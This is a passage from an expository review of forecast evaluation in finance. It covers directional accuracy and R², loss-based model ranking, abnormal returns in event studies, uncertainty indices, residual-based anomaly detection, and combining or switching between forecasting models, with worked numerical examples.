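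Suppose a model gets the direction right with probability $p$, whatever the size of the move. The forecast that minimizes squared error then has the predicted sign and a size of $2p-1$ times the average absolute return. Its R² against a forecast of no change is

$$R^2=\kappa\,(2p-1)^2,$$

where $\kappa$ depends on the distribution of returns. It is 0.64 for normal returns, and Zhang estimates 0.55 for the S&P 500. A model that is right 55% of the time therefore has an R² of only 0.55%, and one that is right 60% of the time has 2.2%. The best average in Saidd's comparison of neural networks, 50.92%, would correspond to about 0.02% with the same $\kappa$.

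This is also the best case. If the model that is right 55% of the time always forecasts a move of average size, instead of a tenth of that, its R² is $0.55\times(2\times0.1-1)$, or −44%. It still predicts the direction correctly 55% of the time, but its forecasts are ten times too large, which is the same fault as the excessive magnitude in Song and Ding's decomposition.

An R² of 0.55% can still be worth a lot of money. Suppose daily volatility is a constant 1%, so the average absolute return is about 0.74% with the same $\kappa$. Buying or selling short according to the forecast earns an average of $0.1\times0.74\%=0.074\%$ a day, for an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.2 before costs. But if the forecast changes direction every other day, the trader trades the equivalent of one full position a day. A cost of 0.05% per position traded would take two-thirds of the profit, and 0.10% would take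 all of it. A slightly less accurate model whose forecasts change direction less often could easily earn more.

Directional accuracy can also make a forecast look better than it is, because it counts every day equally. A trader who is right on 55 days when the market moves 0.5% and wrong on 45 days when it moves 1% loses 17.5% of a fixed stake. Zhang's formula excludes this possibility by assuming that accuracy is unrelated to the size of the move. In Zhang's simulations, forecasts that were bolder when they were right scored well above the curve. The simulations gave the forecaster advance knowledge of which forecasts would be right, so they show what timing skill would look like but provide no evidence that anyone has it.

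### When one score is enough

If a forecast has many users, researchers can check whether a ranking holds across a range of loss functions. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter* (Barendse and Patton, 2021) provides tests for this. The tests also work with Murphy diagrams, which plot forecasts' losses across a whole class of consistent scores. A forecast whose curve is lowest everywhere is the best choice for all users, but if the curves cross, the choice depends on what the forecast is for.

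For a single user with a known decision, the cost of the decision is the score. Suppose a fund sets aside cash to cover next week's losses. Each dollar that it doesn't need costs 1 cent, and each dollar that it lacks costs 19 cents. If $q$ is the reserve and $Y$ the loss, the expected cost is lowest when adding another dollar would cost as much as it saves:

$$1\times P(Y\le q)=19\times P(Y>q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(Y\le q)=0.95.$$

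The fund needs the 95% quantile of its losses, so it should rank models by the average cost of the reserves they recommend, which is the tick loss multiplied by 20 cents. A poor RMSE or log score is no reason to reject the winner. Costs that apply to a whole distribution are harder to specify, but Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini (2023) designed a score for that case in *Proper Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts with Asymmetric Loss Functions*, including a version that emphasizes the tails.

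The data are noisy even when the fund knows its costs. Only one week in 20 should have a loss above the 95% quantile, so two years of weekly forecasts would contain about five such weeks. The ranking also applies only to that fund at its present costs. If the cost of a missing dollar rose to 99 cents, the fund would need the 99% quantile and would have to compare the models again.

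## Using one model's residual or likelihood as a signal

Researchers and risk managers use residuals and likelihoods to rank models, and also to judge things such as how far a merger announcement moved a share price, how uncertain the economy is, or whether a market is behaving abnormally. But a residual is the outcome minus a forecast, so its size depends on the model as well as the event.

Suppose a share index falls 3% in one day, then recovers to end the week down 1%. All the models below forecast a return of zero and assume a normal distribution. A sigma is one standard deviation of the forecast.

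| Model | Forecast volatility | Return | Size of fall | Probability of a fall at least as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily, calm market | 1% | −3% | 3.0 sigma | 0.13% |
| Daily, volatility already raised | 2.5% | −3% | 1.2 sigma | 11.5% |
| Weekly | 2.24% | −1% | 0.45 sigma | 33% |

Such a day should occur about once in three years under the first model and once every nine trading days under the second. The weekly volatility is the calm daily figure multiplied by $\sqrt5$, and by that standard nothing unusual happened. The assumed distribution also matters, since the fat-tailed Student's t distribution from the tail-score example would make the same three-sigma fall several times more likely.

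### The joint-hypothesis problem

Financial economists face the same ambiguity when they test whether markets are efficient, meaning that prices fully reflect available information. Fama (1991) explains in *Efficient Capital Markets* that efficiency can be tested only together with a model of the returns investors would earn if prices were right. If actual returns differ from the model's, the market may be inefficient or the model may be wrong. Fama calls this the joint-hypothesis problem.

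One of Fama's examples shows how the horizon can hide a problem. Suppose a share's true value never changes, but its price wanders away from that value and slowly returns, following an AR(1) with coefficient $\varphi$. The correlation between one $h$-day return and the next is then

$$-\frac{1-\varphi^h}{2}.$$

With $\varphi=0.99$, the autocorrelation of successive returns is −0.005 for daily returns and −0.46 for 250-day returns. The daily residuals from a random walk would look almost like pure noise, even though every departure from the true value is temporary.

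Finding the long-horizon correlation wouldn't prove that investors were irrational either, because it can also appear when the return that investors reasonably require rises and falls over time. The evidence for the correlation is also fragile. Fama and Kenneth French found correlations of about −0.25 to −0.4 for three- to five-year returns between 1926 and 1985, but these disappeared when they left out 1926 to 1940.

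Fama still considers the research useful because academics largely agree on how returns behave, even when they disagree about what that behavior implies about efficiency. He also thinks that studies of price reactions to specific events come closest to separating the two hypotheses.

### Abnormal returns after an event

Kothari and Warner (2006), in *Econometrics of Event Studies*, define the abnormal return of share $i$ as

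$$e_{it}=R_{it}-K_{it},$$

where $R_{it}$ is the actual return and $K_{it}$ is the return that a model predicts without the event. For a single share, the choice of model can change even the sign. Suppose a share falls 4% on a day when the market falls 3%. Compared with an average daily return of about zero, the abnormal return is −4%. If the model instead assumes that the share moves one-for-one with the market (a beta of 1), it is −1%. With a beta of 1.5, it is +0.5%.

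Averaging over many companies whose events fall on different dates removes most of this problem, because the market's rises and falls roughly cancel. The remaining error, in the expected return, is tiny over a day. Kothari and Warner put the typical expected return at 0.05% a day, so using a beta of 1 instead of 1.5 causes an error of about 0.025%, while short event studies typically find abnormal returns of 1% or more. Over three years, however, the same daily error adds up to almost 19%.

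Longer horizons also add noise. In Kothari and Warner's calculations, six shares with average volatility were enough to detect a 10% abnormal return every time if it all occurred on one known day. If it was spread over six months, even 200 shares were enough only 65% of the time. Noise also varies between companies. Among US-listed companies from 1990 to 2002, daily volatility averaged 1.4% in the least volatile tenth and 11.8% in the most volatile tenth. A one-day fall of 5% is therefore 3.6 standard deviations for a typical company in the first group and 0.4 in the second.

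To check an event-study method, researchers can assign imaginary event dates to randomly chosen shares, so that the true average effect is zero. A test at the 5% level should then find an effect 5% of the time. *Measuring long-horizon security price performance* (Kothari and Warner, 1997) used simulations and found rates above 30% for some tests of multi-year returns. The problem persisted across many models of abnormal returns, so changing the model isn't enough to fix it.

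One cause is that companies' abnormal returns are correlated, while simple tests treat them as independent. With $N$ companies and an average correlation of $\rho$, such a test overstates its t-statistic by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

With 100 companies and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is 1.73, so a reported t-statistic of 2.5 should be about 1.4. Volatility also often rises around the event, and a researcher who measures normal volatility beforehand will then find too many significant effects, as in the first row of the −3% example.

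*Evaluating Long Horizon Event Study Methodology* quotes the view that most long-term anomalies "tend to disappear with reasonable changes in technique". A long-run abnormal return is therefore weak evidence of mispricing unless it persists across several benchmarks.

### Uncertainty indices from forecast errors

Jurado, Ludvigson and Ng (2013), in *Measuring Uncertainty*, use forecast errors to measure uncertainty about the whole economy. For series $j$ at horizon $h$, they define uncertainty as

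$$U_{jt}(h)=\sqrt{E\left[\left(y_{j,t+h}-E[y_{j,t+h}\mid I_t]\right)^2\mid I_t\right]},$$

where $I_t$ is the information available at time $t$. This is the expected size of the error that remains after the best possible forecast. A series can therefore move a lot without being uncertain, if the moves are predictable.

They estimated uncertainty for 132 monthly US series from 1960 to 2011. They first forecast each series with a few common factors extracted from 279 economic and financial series, then estimated how the volatility of the forecast errors changed over time. Finally, they averaged the uncertainties of the 132 series.

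The index is higher on average at a 12-month forecast horizon than at a one-month horizon, but it varies less, because distant forecasts approach the long-run mean and their error variance approaches a constant. At 3 and 12 months, the index rose more than 1.65 standard deviations above its mean only during the recessions of 1981–82 and 2007–09. At one month, it also reached or came close to that level during the recession of 1973–74.

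An uncertainty estimate also depends on the forecasting model behind it. Jurado and colleagues compared their uncertainty estimate for S&P 500 returns with one that assumed a constant mean return. Their estimate was lower in every episode of high uncertainty, and much lower in 2007–09, because their model treated part of the market's movement as predictable.

Investors probably could not have predicted that much at the time. The main version of the index uses revised data and forecasting equations fitted to the whole sample. Welch and Goyal found that many predictors of the equity premium fail out of sample. If the equations fit past noise, the index understates how uncertain investors were. Jurado and colleagues also built a version from out-of-sample forecasts as a check.

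Their index behaves very differently from stock market volatility, which many researchers use as a proxy for economic uncertainty. It barely rose in October 1987, when share prices had their largest one-day percentage fall on record. Shocks to the index had a half-life of 53 months, compared with 4 months for stock market volatility. The economist Nicholas Bloom had counted 17 episodes of high stock market volatility, compared with three episodes of high uncertainty in the index. Part of the gap arises because Bloom measured volatility relative to a moving trend, and the same rule gives five episodes in the index.

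The index also depends on which series it averages. Jurado and colleagues used 147 additional financial series to make forecasts but left the uncertainties of those series out of the average. Including them would have turned the index into a measure of financial volatility. *Measuring Uncertainty and its Impact* lists entirely different measures that other researchers use, including disagreement in business surveys and counts of newspaper articles. A claim that uncertainty has risen therefore needs to specify the measure and, where relevant, the horizon.

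Residuals can also show what a model has left out, but the result again depends on the model. *Distributionally Robust Recovery of Omitted Factors from Forecast Residuals* (Liu and Cheng, 2026) applies the same search for missing factors to the errors of two models that forecast US Treasury yields one month ahead. The search selected a business-cycle factor in both cases, but it was statistically significant for the linear model and not for the more accurate random forest. The forest may already have captured most of the business cycle, so a factor can affect yields even if it isn't significant in a model's residuals.

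### Residuals as anomaly detectors

A simple way to detect anomalies is to flag every value outside a model's prediction interval. *ModelRadar* (Cerqueira, Roque and Soares, 2025) did this for 75,797 monthly and quarterly series from forecasting datasets that cover many fields. It used the 99% interval of the seasonal naive model, which repeats the latest value from the same season. Of the 24 methods compared, the neural network NHITS was the most accurate on normal values, but several others, including exponential smoothing, were more accurate on anomalies. These anomalies depend on the choice of the seasonal naive model, and some of them might fall inside the interval of a model that follows trends.

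In *An Interpretable Ensemble-Based Generative Framework for Anomaly Detection*, Martinez (2026) tested detectors on simulated data with known anomalies. Martinez's own detector, ReGEN-TAD, uses a neural network to reconstruct a window of recent returns and forecast the next few days. It combines six signals, including the forecast error, the reconstruction error and how unusual the network's internal summary of the window is.

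The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of anomalies detected):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

The table shows F1 for three detectors when anomalies made up 1% to 5% of the data.

| Anomaly | GARCH | Linear regression | ReGEN-TAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| New trend | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
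| Doubled variance | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Single spike | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Shift in a quarter of the series | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

The regression's residuals were best at detecting higher variance, while GARCH did poorly, presumably because it soon adapts to the new level. But the regression's sensitivity also led to false alarms. When volatility drifted slowly and the data contained no anomalies, it raised them 26% of the time, compared with 4% for GARCH and an intended rate of 5%. This is the same trade-off as in the −3% example, where only one of the models had already adjusted to a turbulent market.

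The best horizon also varied with the type of anomaly. These are the F1 scores of ReGEN-TAD.

| Anomaly | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Contagion between assets | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Bear market | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Liquidity dry-up | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

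Martinez suggests that a longer window helps with flash crashes because it includes their aftermath. For most other anomalies, the extra forecast error at long horizons makes normal and abnormal periods harder to tell apart.

Martinez also argues that a single residual or likelihood can't reliably identify anomalies because no forecasting model is best everywhere. That doesn't follow from forecast rankings alone, since a slightly less accurate model can still flag a crash. The detection experiments are better evidence, but Martinez designed both the winning detector and the anomalies. The results for one competitor, TimeGPT, are also identical to four decimals at low and high rates of anomalies, which is hard to explain if the simulated data differed. ReGEN-TAD's score did rise sharply in September 2008 and February 2020, but almost any measure of volatility would have done the same.

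### Scaled residuals and probability integral transforms

The simplest remedy is to divide each residual by the volatility that the model forecast for that day:

$$z_t=\frac{e_t}{\hat\sigma_t}.$$

Scaling residuals by forecast volatility prevents a detector from flagging half the days in a turbulent month. But a scaled residual measures how surprising a return is, and an investor who loses 3% loses the same amount whether the fall was 3 sigma or 1.2 sigma. Scaling also helps only if the volatility forecast is good. Kothari and Warner report that scaling typically makes little difference in short-horizon event studies.

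A probability integral transform (PIT) uses the whole forecast distribution. If $F_t$ is the cumulative distribution that the model forecast, the PIT of the outcome $y_t$ is

$$u_t=F_t(y_t),$$

the probability that the forecast gave to an outcome at or below the actual one. For the −3% day, it is 0.0013 with a volatility of 1% and 0.115 with a volatility of 2.5%.

PITs are easier to interpret than raw likelihoods. With a volatility of 2.5%, the −3% day has a log density of −2.56, and the chance of a fall at least that large is 11.5%. With a volatility of 1%, a fall of 1.8% has the same log density, but the chance of a fall at least that large is only 3.5%. A detector that flagged every day below a fixed likelihood would treat these two days alike. It would also flag more of the ordinary days when volatility is high, because a wider distribution has a lower density around its centre.

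If the forecast distributions are correct, PITs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 5% of them should be below 0.05. Too many near 0 and 1 mean the distributions are too narrow, and too many in the middle mean they are too wide. Rossi and Sekhposyan's *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Indices Based on Nowcast and Forecast Error Distributions* uses a similar idea to measure uncertainty, comparing each new forecast error with the historical distribution of errors.

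But an even spread doesn't prove that a model is useful. A forecaster who used the long-run distribution of returns every day would eventually get evenly spread PITs, but the very low ones would cluster in crises. PITs from correct one-day forecasts should also be independent from one day to the next, so checking for clusters is useful. As with a 99% VaR, the extreme tail is harder to check because it contains so few observations.

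### Agreement across models, horizons and aggregation levels

Another remedy is to raise an alarm only when several models agree. Suppose three detectors each flag 5% of normal days and 60% of anomalies, and their errors are independent. Requiring all three to agree reduces false alarms to about 0.01% of normal days, but reduces detection to 22% of anomalies. Requiring at least two to agree gives false alarms on 0.7% of normal days and detects 65% of anomalies, which is better than any single detector on both measures.

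Real models' errors are rarely independent. Three GARCH models fitted to the same calm years could all underestimate volatility, so their agreement would add little evidence. Agreement between models that work in different ways is stronger evidence, even if some of them are less accurate. Disagreement can be informative too. In the −3% example, the two daily models disagree only about whether the market was already turbulent, which an analyst can check.

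Using several horizons helps to detect slow declines. If an index falls 1% on each of five days and its daily volatility is 1%, each fall is only one sigma. The weekly fall of 5% is 2.2 sigma, and a fall at least that large has a probability of 1.3%. Grouping assets can help in the same way. Suppose 100 shares each have a volatility of 2% and a pairwise correlation of 0.1. If all of them fall 2%, that is one sigma for each share but three sigma for an equally weighted index. A sharp fall in a single share could still go unnoticed in the index, so it is useful to check both levels.

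Each extra horizon or grouping also adds a chance of a false alarm. A stricter threshold for each test fixes this but misses more real anomalies.

### The case for one fixed model

All these remedies involve choices, which people can make to get the answer they want. For example, lawyers and economists use event studies to assess damages in liability cases, where each side would prefer a different abnormal return. Someone who could choose afterwards among 20 independent models, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would find an "anomaly" on 64% of ordinary days. Fixing a simple model in advance makes this much harder to do.

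A fixed method also makes values easier to compare over time. Ludvigson's *Uncertainty Data* page reports that macroeconomic uncertainty fell 4.4% and financial uncertainty 6.3% between the end of June and the end of December 2025. If the researchers had switched to a better forecasting model during that period, it would be hard to tell how much of the fall came from the economy. Even with a fixed method, re-estimating the model on new data can change past values, so the older versions of the indexes kept on the page are useful.

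Simple models can work well too. Simple risk adjustments are quite effective in short event studies. In Martinez's first set of simulations, GARCH had the second-highest average F1 of 11 detectors, 0.59 against 0.62 for ReGEN-TAD, and ran in about 0.02 seconds instead of 25. But in a second set, designed to resemble market events, it came sixth, with 0.49 against 0.77.

The meaning of a model's alarms can change even if the model doesn't. Under a model with a constant daily volatility of 1%, a 3% fall is always a three-sigma move, which is useful for comparing the severity of falls in different decades. But if actual volatility rises to 2.5%, moves of more than 3% in either direction will occur on 23% of days instead of 0.3%, and an alarm will no longer indicate a rare event.

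A reasonable compromise is to use one simple model as the main measure and choose a few alternatives before any event occurs. For the −3% day, an analyst could report 3.0 sigma against normal volatility, 1.2 sigma against the latest volatility forecast and 0.45 sigma for the week. Readers would know that the fall was large by normal standards, the market was already turbulent, and the market had recovered most of the loss by the end of the week.

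## Tests of combining and switching models

Since no model dominates, a forecaster can average several models or switch between them. Switching can improve forecasts more when the forecaster picks the right model, but unlike averaging, it requires knowing which model will do best next.

### Why averages help

Suppose $N$ models make unbiased forecasts, their errors all have variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$. The error of the equally weighted average then has variance

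$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}\right).$$

If two models' errors each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, the error of their average forecast has a variance of $0.6+0.4/2=0.8$. With ten such models the variance would be 0.64, but adding more could never bring it below 0.6, because averaging reduces only the part of the errors that the models don't share. When the target is a return, nearly all of the error comes from the unpredictable part of the return, which every model misses. The correlation is then close to one, and averaging reduces the variance very little.

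The identity that Song and Ding applied to repeated training runs also holds for different models. The squared error of an averaged forecast is never higher than the average of the models' squared errors, and the more the forecasts differ, the further it falls below that average. Averaging therefore beats picking a model at random whenever the forecasts differ, but it doesn't necessarily beat the best model. If two models have error variances of 1 and 1.44 and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the averaged forecast has an error variance of 0.97, slightly lower than the better model's. With a correlation of 0.9, the variance rises to 1.15, clearly higher than the better model's.

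### Equal and estimated weights

The obvious improvement is to give the better model more weight. For two models with error standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the best weight on model 1 is

$$w^*=\frac{\sigma_2^2-\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

With variances of 1 and 1.44, this weight is 0.92 if the correlation is 0.8, 1.29 if it is 0.9 and 1.88 if it is 0.95. A weight above 1 means a negative weight on the other model. A small error in the estimated correlation therefore changes the weights a lot. Zhu and Timmermann (2021) warn in *Conditional Rotation Between Forecasting Models* that highly correlated forecasts often lead to large, volatile weights and poor results on new data.

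Estimating weights from $n$ past forecasts increases the combined forecast's error variance by a fraction of roughly $1/n$ for each free weight. If two models' errors each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, equal weights reduce the variance to 0.95. Estimating the weight from 20 past forecasts adds about $0.95/20\approx0.05$, which roughly cancels the gain. With 13 models there are 12 free weights, so estimating them from even ten years of monthly forecasts would add about 10% to the variance. This calculation assumes that the models' relative accuracy never changes. If it does, the estimated weights will also be out of date.

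One compromise is to ignore the correlations and weight each model by the inverse of its past squared errors. Thomadakis (2016), in *Do Combination Forecasts Outperform the Historical Average?*, uses weights of this kind with a discount factor $\delta$:

$$w_i=\frac{1/D_i}{\sum_j 1/D_j},\qquad D_i=\sum_{s}\delta^{\,s}e_{i,t-s}^2,$$

where $e_{i,t-s}$ is model $i$'s error $s$ months ago. With $\delta=0.9$, an error from a year ago counts 28% as much as the latest one. These weights are always positive, but they differ little from equal weights when the models are similar. If one model's past squared error is 5% above another's, the weights are 0.51 and 0.49.

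### Combined forecasts of the equity premium

Welch and Goyal found that single predictors of the equity premium mostly failed to beat the historical average. In *Out-of-Sample Equity Premium Prediction*, Rapach, Strauss and Zhou (2010) responded by combining the forecasts. They argued that uncertainty about the right model and instability over time damage each regression, and found that combinations beat the historical average consistently and by a statistically significant margin. *Predicting Equity Risk Premium* (Anshuman and Sharma, 2025) reports that Rapach and colleagues attributed this to using information from several variables while making the forecasts less volatile.

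The lower volatility may explain much of the gain. A regression on one predictor forecasts the historical mean plus an adjustment. Averaging 15 such regressions divides each predictor's adjustment by 15, so the combined forecast stays close to the mean. Song and Ding's decomposition showed that return forecasts are often too large, and averaging is a simple way to shrink them.

The result has weakened in later data. Denk and Löffler (2024), in *Predicting the Equity Premium with Combination Forecasts*, found no evidence of predictive ability in recent decades, whether they used combinations, penalized regressions or methods that condense many predictors into a few. They say an important reason is that the individual models' errors have become more correlated.

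The variance formula shows that a small rise in the correlation between models' errors can make their combination less accurate than the historical average. Suppose each of 15 models has 2% more squared error than the historical average. If their errors have a correlation of 0.96, the combination has an R² of 1.8%. If the correlation rises to 0.99, the R² falls to −1.0%, even though the individual models are no less accurate.

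Different sample periods probably explain some of the apparent disagreement between studies. Zhu and Timmermann averaged 17 one-predictor forecasts of quarterly US returns from 1967 to 2019, and the average had 2.3% less squared error than the historical mean. Anshuman and Sharma tested monthly returns from 2005 to 2020 only, and their average forecast did not beat the historical mean. The longer test includes the earlier decades, when combinations did well.

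Combining forecasts also did poorly in Germany. Thomadakis used nine predictors of monthly stock returns and found that combinations didn't consistently beat the historical average. The gap between long-term and short-term interest rates did so on its own, with an R² of 0.64% from 1985 to 2012. Averaging it with eight weaker predictors diluted its signal, but to use it alone, an investor in 1985 would have had to know which of the nine to choose.

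### Pools of density forecasts

Forecasters can also combine whole probability distributions. A linear pool of two models gives each outcome the density

$$p(y)=w\,p_A(y)+(1-w)\,p_B(y),$$

and the best $w$ is the one with the highest average log score. Geweke and Amisano (2011), in *Optimal Prediction Pools*, studied such pools with six models of S&P 500 returns. Several models had positive weights in the best pool, including some that were clearly inferior on their own.

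For example, suppose model A forecasts a narrow distribution of returns and model B a wide one. On 80% of days the return is small, and A gives it a density of 0.40 while B gives it 0.20. On the other 20% the return is large, and A gives it 0.01 while B gives it 0.10.

| Forecast | Density on ordinary days | Density on extreme days | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.01 | −1.65 |
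| Model B | 0.20 | 0.10 | −1.75 |
| Equal weights | 0.30 | 0.055 | −1.54 |
| Best pool (69% A) | 0.34 | 0.038 | −1.52 |

B has the lower score, but it protects the pool on days when A does very badly. Equal weights are nearly as good as the best weights here, so a forecaster would lose little by using them instead of estimating weights.

If one model were true, the best pool would eventually give it all the weight, because the true distribution has the highest expected log score. Positive weights on several models therefore suggest that none of them is true.

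Bayesian model averaging, unlike the pool, weights models by the probability that each is the true one. A's log score is higher than B's by 0.094 a day, so after 100 typical days the odds in favour of A are about $e^{9.4}$, or 12,000 to 1. B's weight falls almost to zero, even though including B improves the pool. Geweke and Amisano also found that a model with a positive weight in one pool can have none once other models are removed. A model's weight in a pool therefore measures what it adds to that pool, not how good it is on its own.

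### Switching on a monitoring variable

The Giacomini-White test asks whether anything known today predicts which model will do better next. Zhu and Timmermann turn this into a forecasting rule. They regress the difference in squared error between models 1 and 2 on a monitoring variable $z_t$, such as unemployment:

$$e_{1,t+1}^2-e_{2,t+1}^2=\theta_0+\theta_1 z_t+u_{t+1}.$$

The rule is to use model 2 if the predicted difference is positive and model 1 otherwise. It can help only if the predicted difference changes sign, which does not happen when one model is always much better than the other.

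Their simulations compare a small model that always forecasts zero with a larger one that uses a predictor. The monitoring variable is useful if it helps predict whether the next shock will have the same sign as the larger model's forecast. The table shows how the effect of switching on mean squared error varied with the correlation between the monitoring variable and the product of the predictor and the shock.

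| Correlation | Strong predictor: against larger model | Against equal weights | Weak predictor: against larger model | Against equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −13.5% | −18.9% | −7.0% | −7.0% |
| 0.38 | −4.7% | −10.7% | −3.9% | −3.8% |
| 0.19 | +0.4% | −5.9% | −0.9% | −0.9% |
| 0.06 | +1.5% | −4.9% | +0.5% | +0.6% |

The strong predictor explains about 23% of the variance of the outcome, and the weak one about 3%. Equal weights do badly with the strong predictor because half the weight goes to a model that omits it. With the weak predictor, which is more like the case of returns, switching does much better than an average only if the monitoring variable is good.

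A correlation of 0.6 is hard to achieve, and a variable that strong may be more useful inside the forecasting model. Zhu and Timmermann tried adding the monitoring variable and its interaction with the predictor to the regression. This was usually 5% to 10% more accurate than switching when the variable was very strong, but was slightly less accurate when it was weak, because the extra coefficients added noise.

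### When past performance predicts future performance

The simplest monitoring variable is the models' recent relative accuracy. It is informative if the models rely on different variables that change slowly, since the conditions that favour one model this quarter will probably still favour it next quarter. Otherwise, it is often a poor guide to future relative accuracy.

Zhu and Timmermann tested a rule based on forecasts' relative accuracy over the previous four quarters. They applied it to two sets of US inflation forecasts from 1968 to 2014, one from Federal Reserve staff and one from a survey of professional forecasters. Measured against the final, revised inflation data, which nobody had at the time, the rule's squared error was 13% to 20% lower than that of the Federal Reserve forecasts, the better of the two sets. Measured against the figures available two quarters after the quarter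 being forecast, its squared error was 4% higher one quarter ahead, 1% higher two quarters ahead, and 7% lower three and four quarters ahead.

For stock returns, switching mostly failed. The rule chose between the historical mean and a regression on one of 17 predictors. With unemployment (relative to its usual level) as the monitoring variable, the rule beat the regression for 10 of the 17 predictors but the historical mean for only three. When Zhu and Timmermann let the rule choose between the historical mean and the average of all 17 forecasts, it did about as well as that average alone.

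Anshuman and Sharma report a more successful rule. Using data from May 1996 to December 2004, they found that the ratio of earnings to share prices was the best predictor in months with a normal VIX, and inflation was the best in months with a high one. From 2005 to 2020, switching between the two beat the historical average by a statistically significant margin.

They fixed the pair before the test period began, which makes the result more credible. But they chose it from 196 possible pairs (14 candidates for each regime) using only 104 months of data. The test period also contains few separate episodes of high uncertainty, so it would be worth testing the pair in other countries before relying on it.

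### The cost of recognizing a regime late

Suppose a year has 230 calm days and a crisis that lasts 20 days. Model A has a daily loss of 1 on calm days and 3 on crisis days, while model B has 1.5 and 2. Always using A gives a total loss of 290. Using A on calm days and switching to B for exactly the crisis days reduces the total to 270.

Now suppose the forecaster uses whichever model had the lower average loss over the past 30 days. A's lead from the calm period keeps it in use for the first 11 days of the crisis. The forecaster then uses B for the last nine crisis days, which reduces the total loss by 9, and for the next 20 calm days, which increases it by 10. The total loss is 291, slightly worse than never switching. With a 60-day window, the crisis ends before the rule selects B.

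A shorter window reacts faster, but because real losses are noisy, the rule would often switch for no reason. In this example, each calm day spent on model B raises the total loss by 0.5, so 40 such days a year would cancel the gain from perfect timing in the crisis. Forward-looking variables such as the VIX can help, but Zhong's VIX rule for volatility forecasts still did worse than HAR.

Switching models is more promising when regimes last much longer than it takes to recognize them, or when choosing the wrong model does little harm. Changing the weights gradually also limits the harm from a false alarm.

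### Weights that follow performance

Online expert aggregation adjusts the weights a little after each outcome. The "experts" are just forecasting models. Remlinger, Alasseur and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Aggregation for Financial Forecasting*, used a version called Bernstein Online Aggregation, which updates the weight of model $k$ by

$$w_{k,t}\propto w_{k,t-1}\exp\left[-\eta\,\ell_{k,t}(1+\eta\,\ell_{k,t})\right].$$

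Here $\ell_{k,t}$ is the model's loss minus the combination's loss, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose two models start with equal weights and $\eta=1$. If one model's loss is 0.1 below the combination's and the other's is 0.1 above, their new weights are 0.55 and 0.45. A high learning rate soon puts nearly all the weight on the model that has done best recently, while a low one keeps the weights nearly equal.

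The theory measures success by regret, the total loss of the combination minus that of the best fixed set of weights in hindsight. With a suitable rule, the average regret per period shrinks towards zero however the market behaves, as long as losses are bounded. But the guarantee is only relative, so a combination of bad models can still be bad. It also allows a long period of poor performance at the start.

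Remlinger and colleagues applied the method to 13 models that forecast monthly returns on US stocks. Each model's portfolio held the 10% of stocks with the highest forecasts and a short position in the 10% with the lowest. The table covers 1987 to 2016.

| Method | Annual Sharpe ratio | Worst monthly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed weights in hindsight | 2.92 | 7% |
| Online aggregation | 2.77 | 8% |
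| Best single model (a neural network) | 2.74 | 16% |
| Best weights from the previous year | 2.60 | 16% |
| Equal weights | 2.56 | 18% |
| Best weights from 1986, never updated | 2.28 | 13% |

Online aggregation had a Sharpe ratio only 0.03 higher than that of the best single model, a difference that could easily be chance. Its worst monthly loss was half as large, but that figure depends on a single month. On average, two of the 13 models had 67% of the weight, so the method mostly found good models and stayed with them. Its weights changed noticeably in 2001, when the technology bubble burst, but hardly at all in 2008.

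Equal weights were much better for small companies. Among the 1,000 smallest stocks, they had a Sharpe ratio of 3.07, compared with 2.59 for online aggregation and 2.57 for the best single model. Their annual return was lower, at 73% compared with 97%, but their volatility was also lower, at 24% compared with 37%. (Returns this high on tiny stocks would be hard to earn in practice.) Among the 1,000 largest stocks, online aggregation led with a ratio of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for equal weights. The online method chose its weights to approach the returns of an ideal portfolio, not to reduce volatility, which may be why it missed the benefit of diversification among small stocks.

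### The best model afterwards and the best choice beforehand

The neural network with a Sharpe ratio of 2.74 was the best single model over the whole test, but nobody knew that in 1987. An investor might instead have chosen the weights that performed best in 1986. Those weights apparently put everything on one of the linear regressions, since all eight performance figures that Remlinger and colleagues report for them are identical to that regression's. An investor who picked the winner of 1986 and kept it would therefore have had a Sharpe ratio of 2.28, which even equal weights clearly beat.

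Combining models did not perform best in *The Effectiveness of Metamodeling in Predicting the Sign of Asset Returns* (Donoiu, 2026). The study used data from 2001 to 2024 to forecast whether each of 30 shares and share indexes would rise or fall the next day. Its "metamodel" combined five models. If at least four of them agreed on the direction, it used their forecast. Otherwise it used the forecast of the model that had been most accurate on the training data.

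| Model | Correct direction |
|---|---|
| ARIMA | 51.30% |
| Logistic regression | 51.25% |
| Metamodel | 51.08% |
| LSTM | 50.25% |
| XGBoost | 50.05% |
| Random forest | 49.98% |

The metamodel came third, but it beat the five models' average of 50.57%, which is what a forecaster would expect from picking one at random. The rule for disagreements probably hurt its performance. Random forests and XGBoost can fit training data very closely, so the rule may often have selected one of the least accurate models. Donoiu also acknowledges the risk of overfitting.

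Donoiu also compared the metamodel with the best single model in each ten-year window. The metamodel did much worse here: it lost in 82% of cases and was 1.58 percentage points less accurate on average. The best model was presumably picked by its accuracy on the test days, which nobody could have known beforehand.

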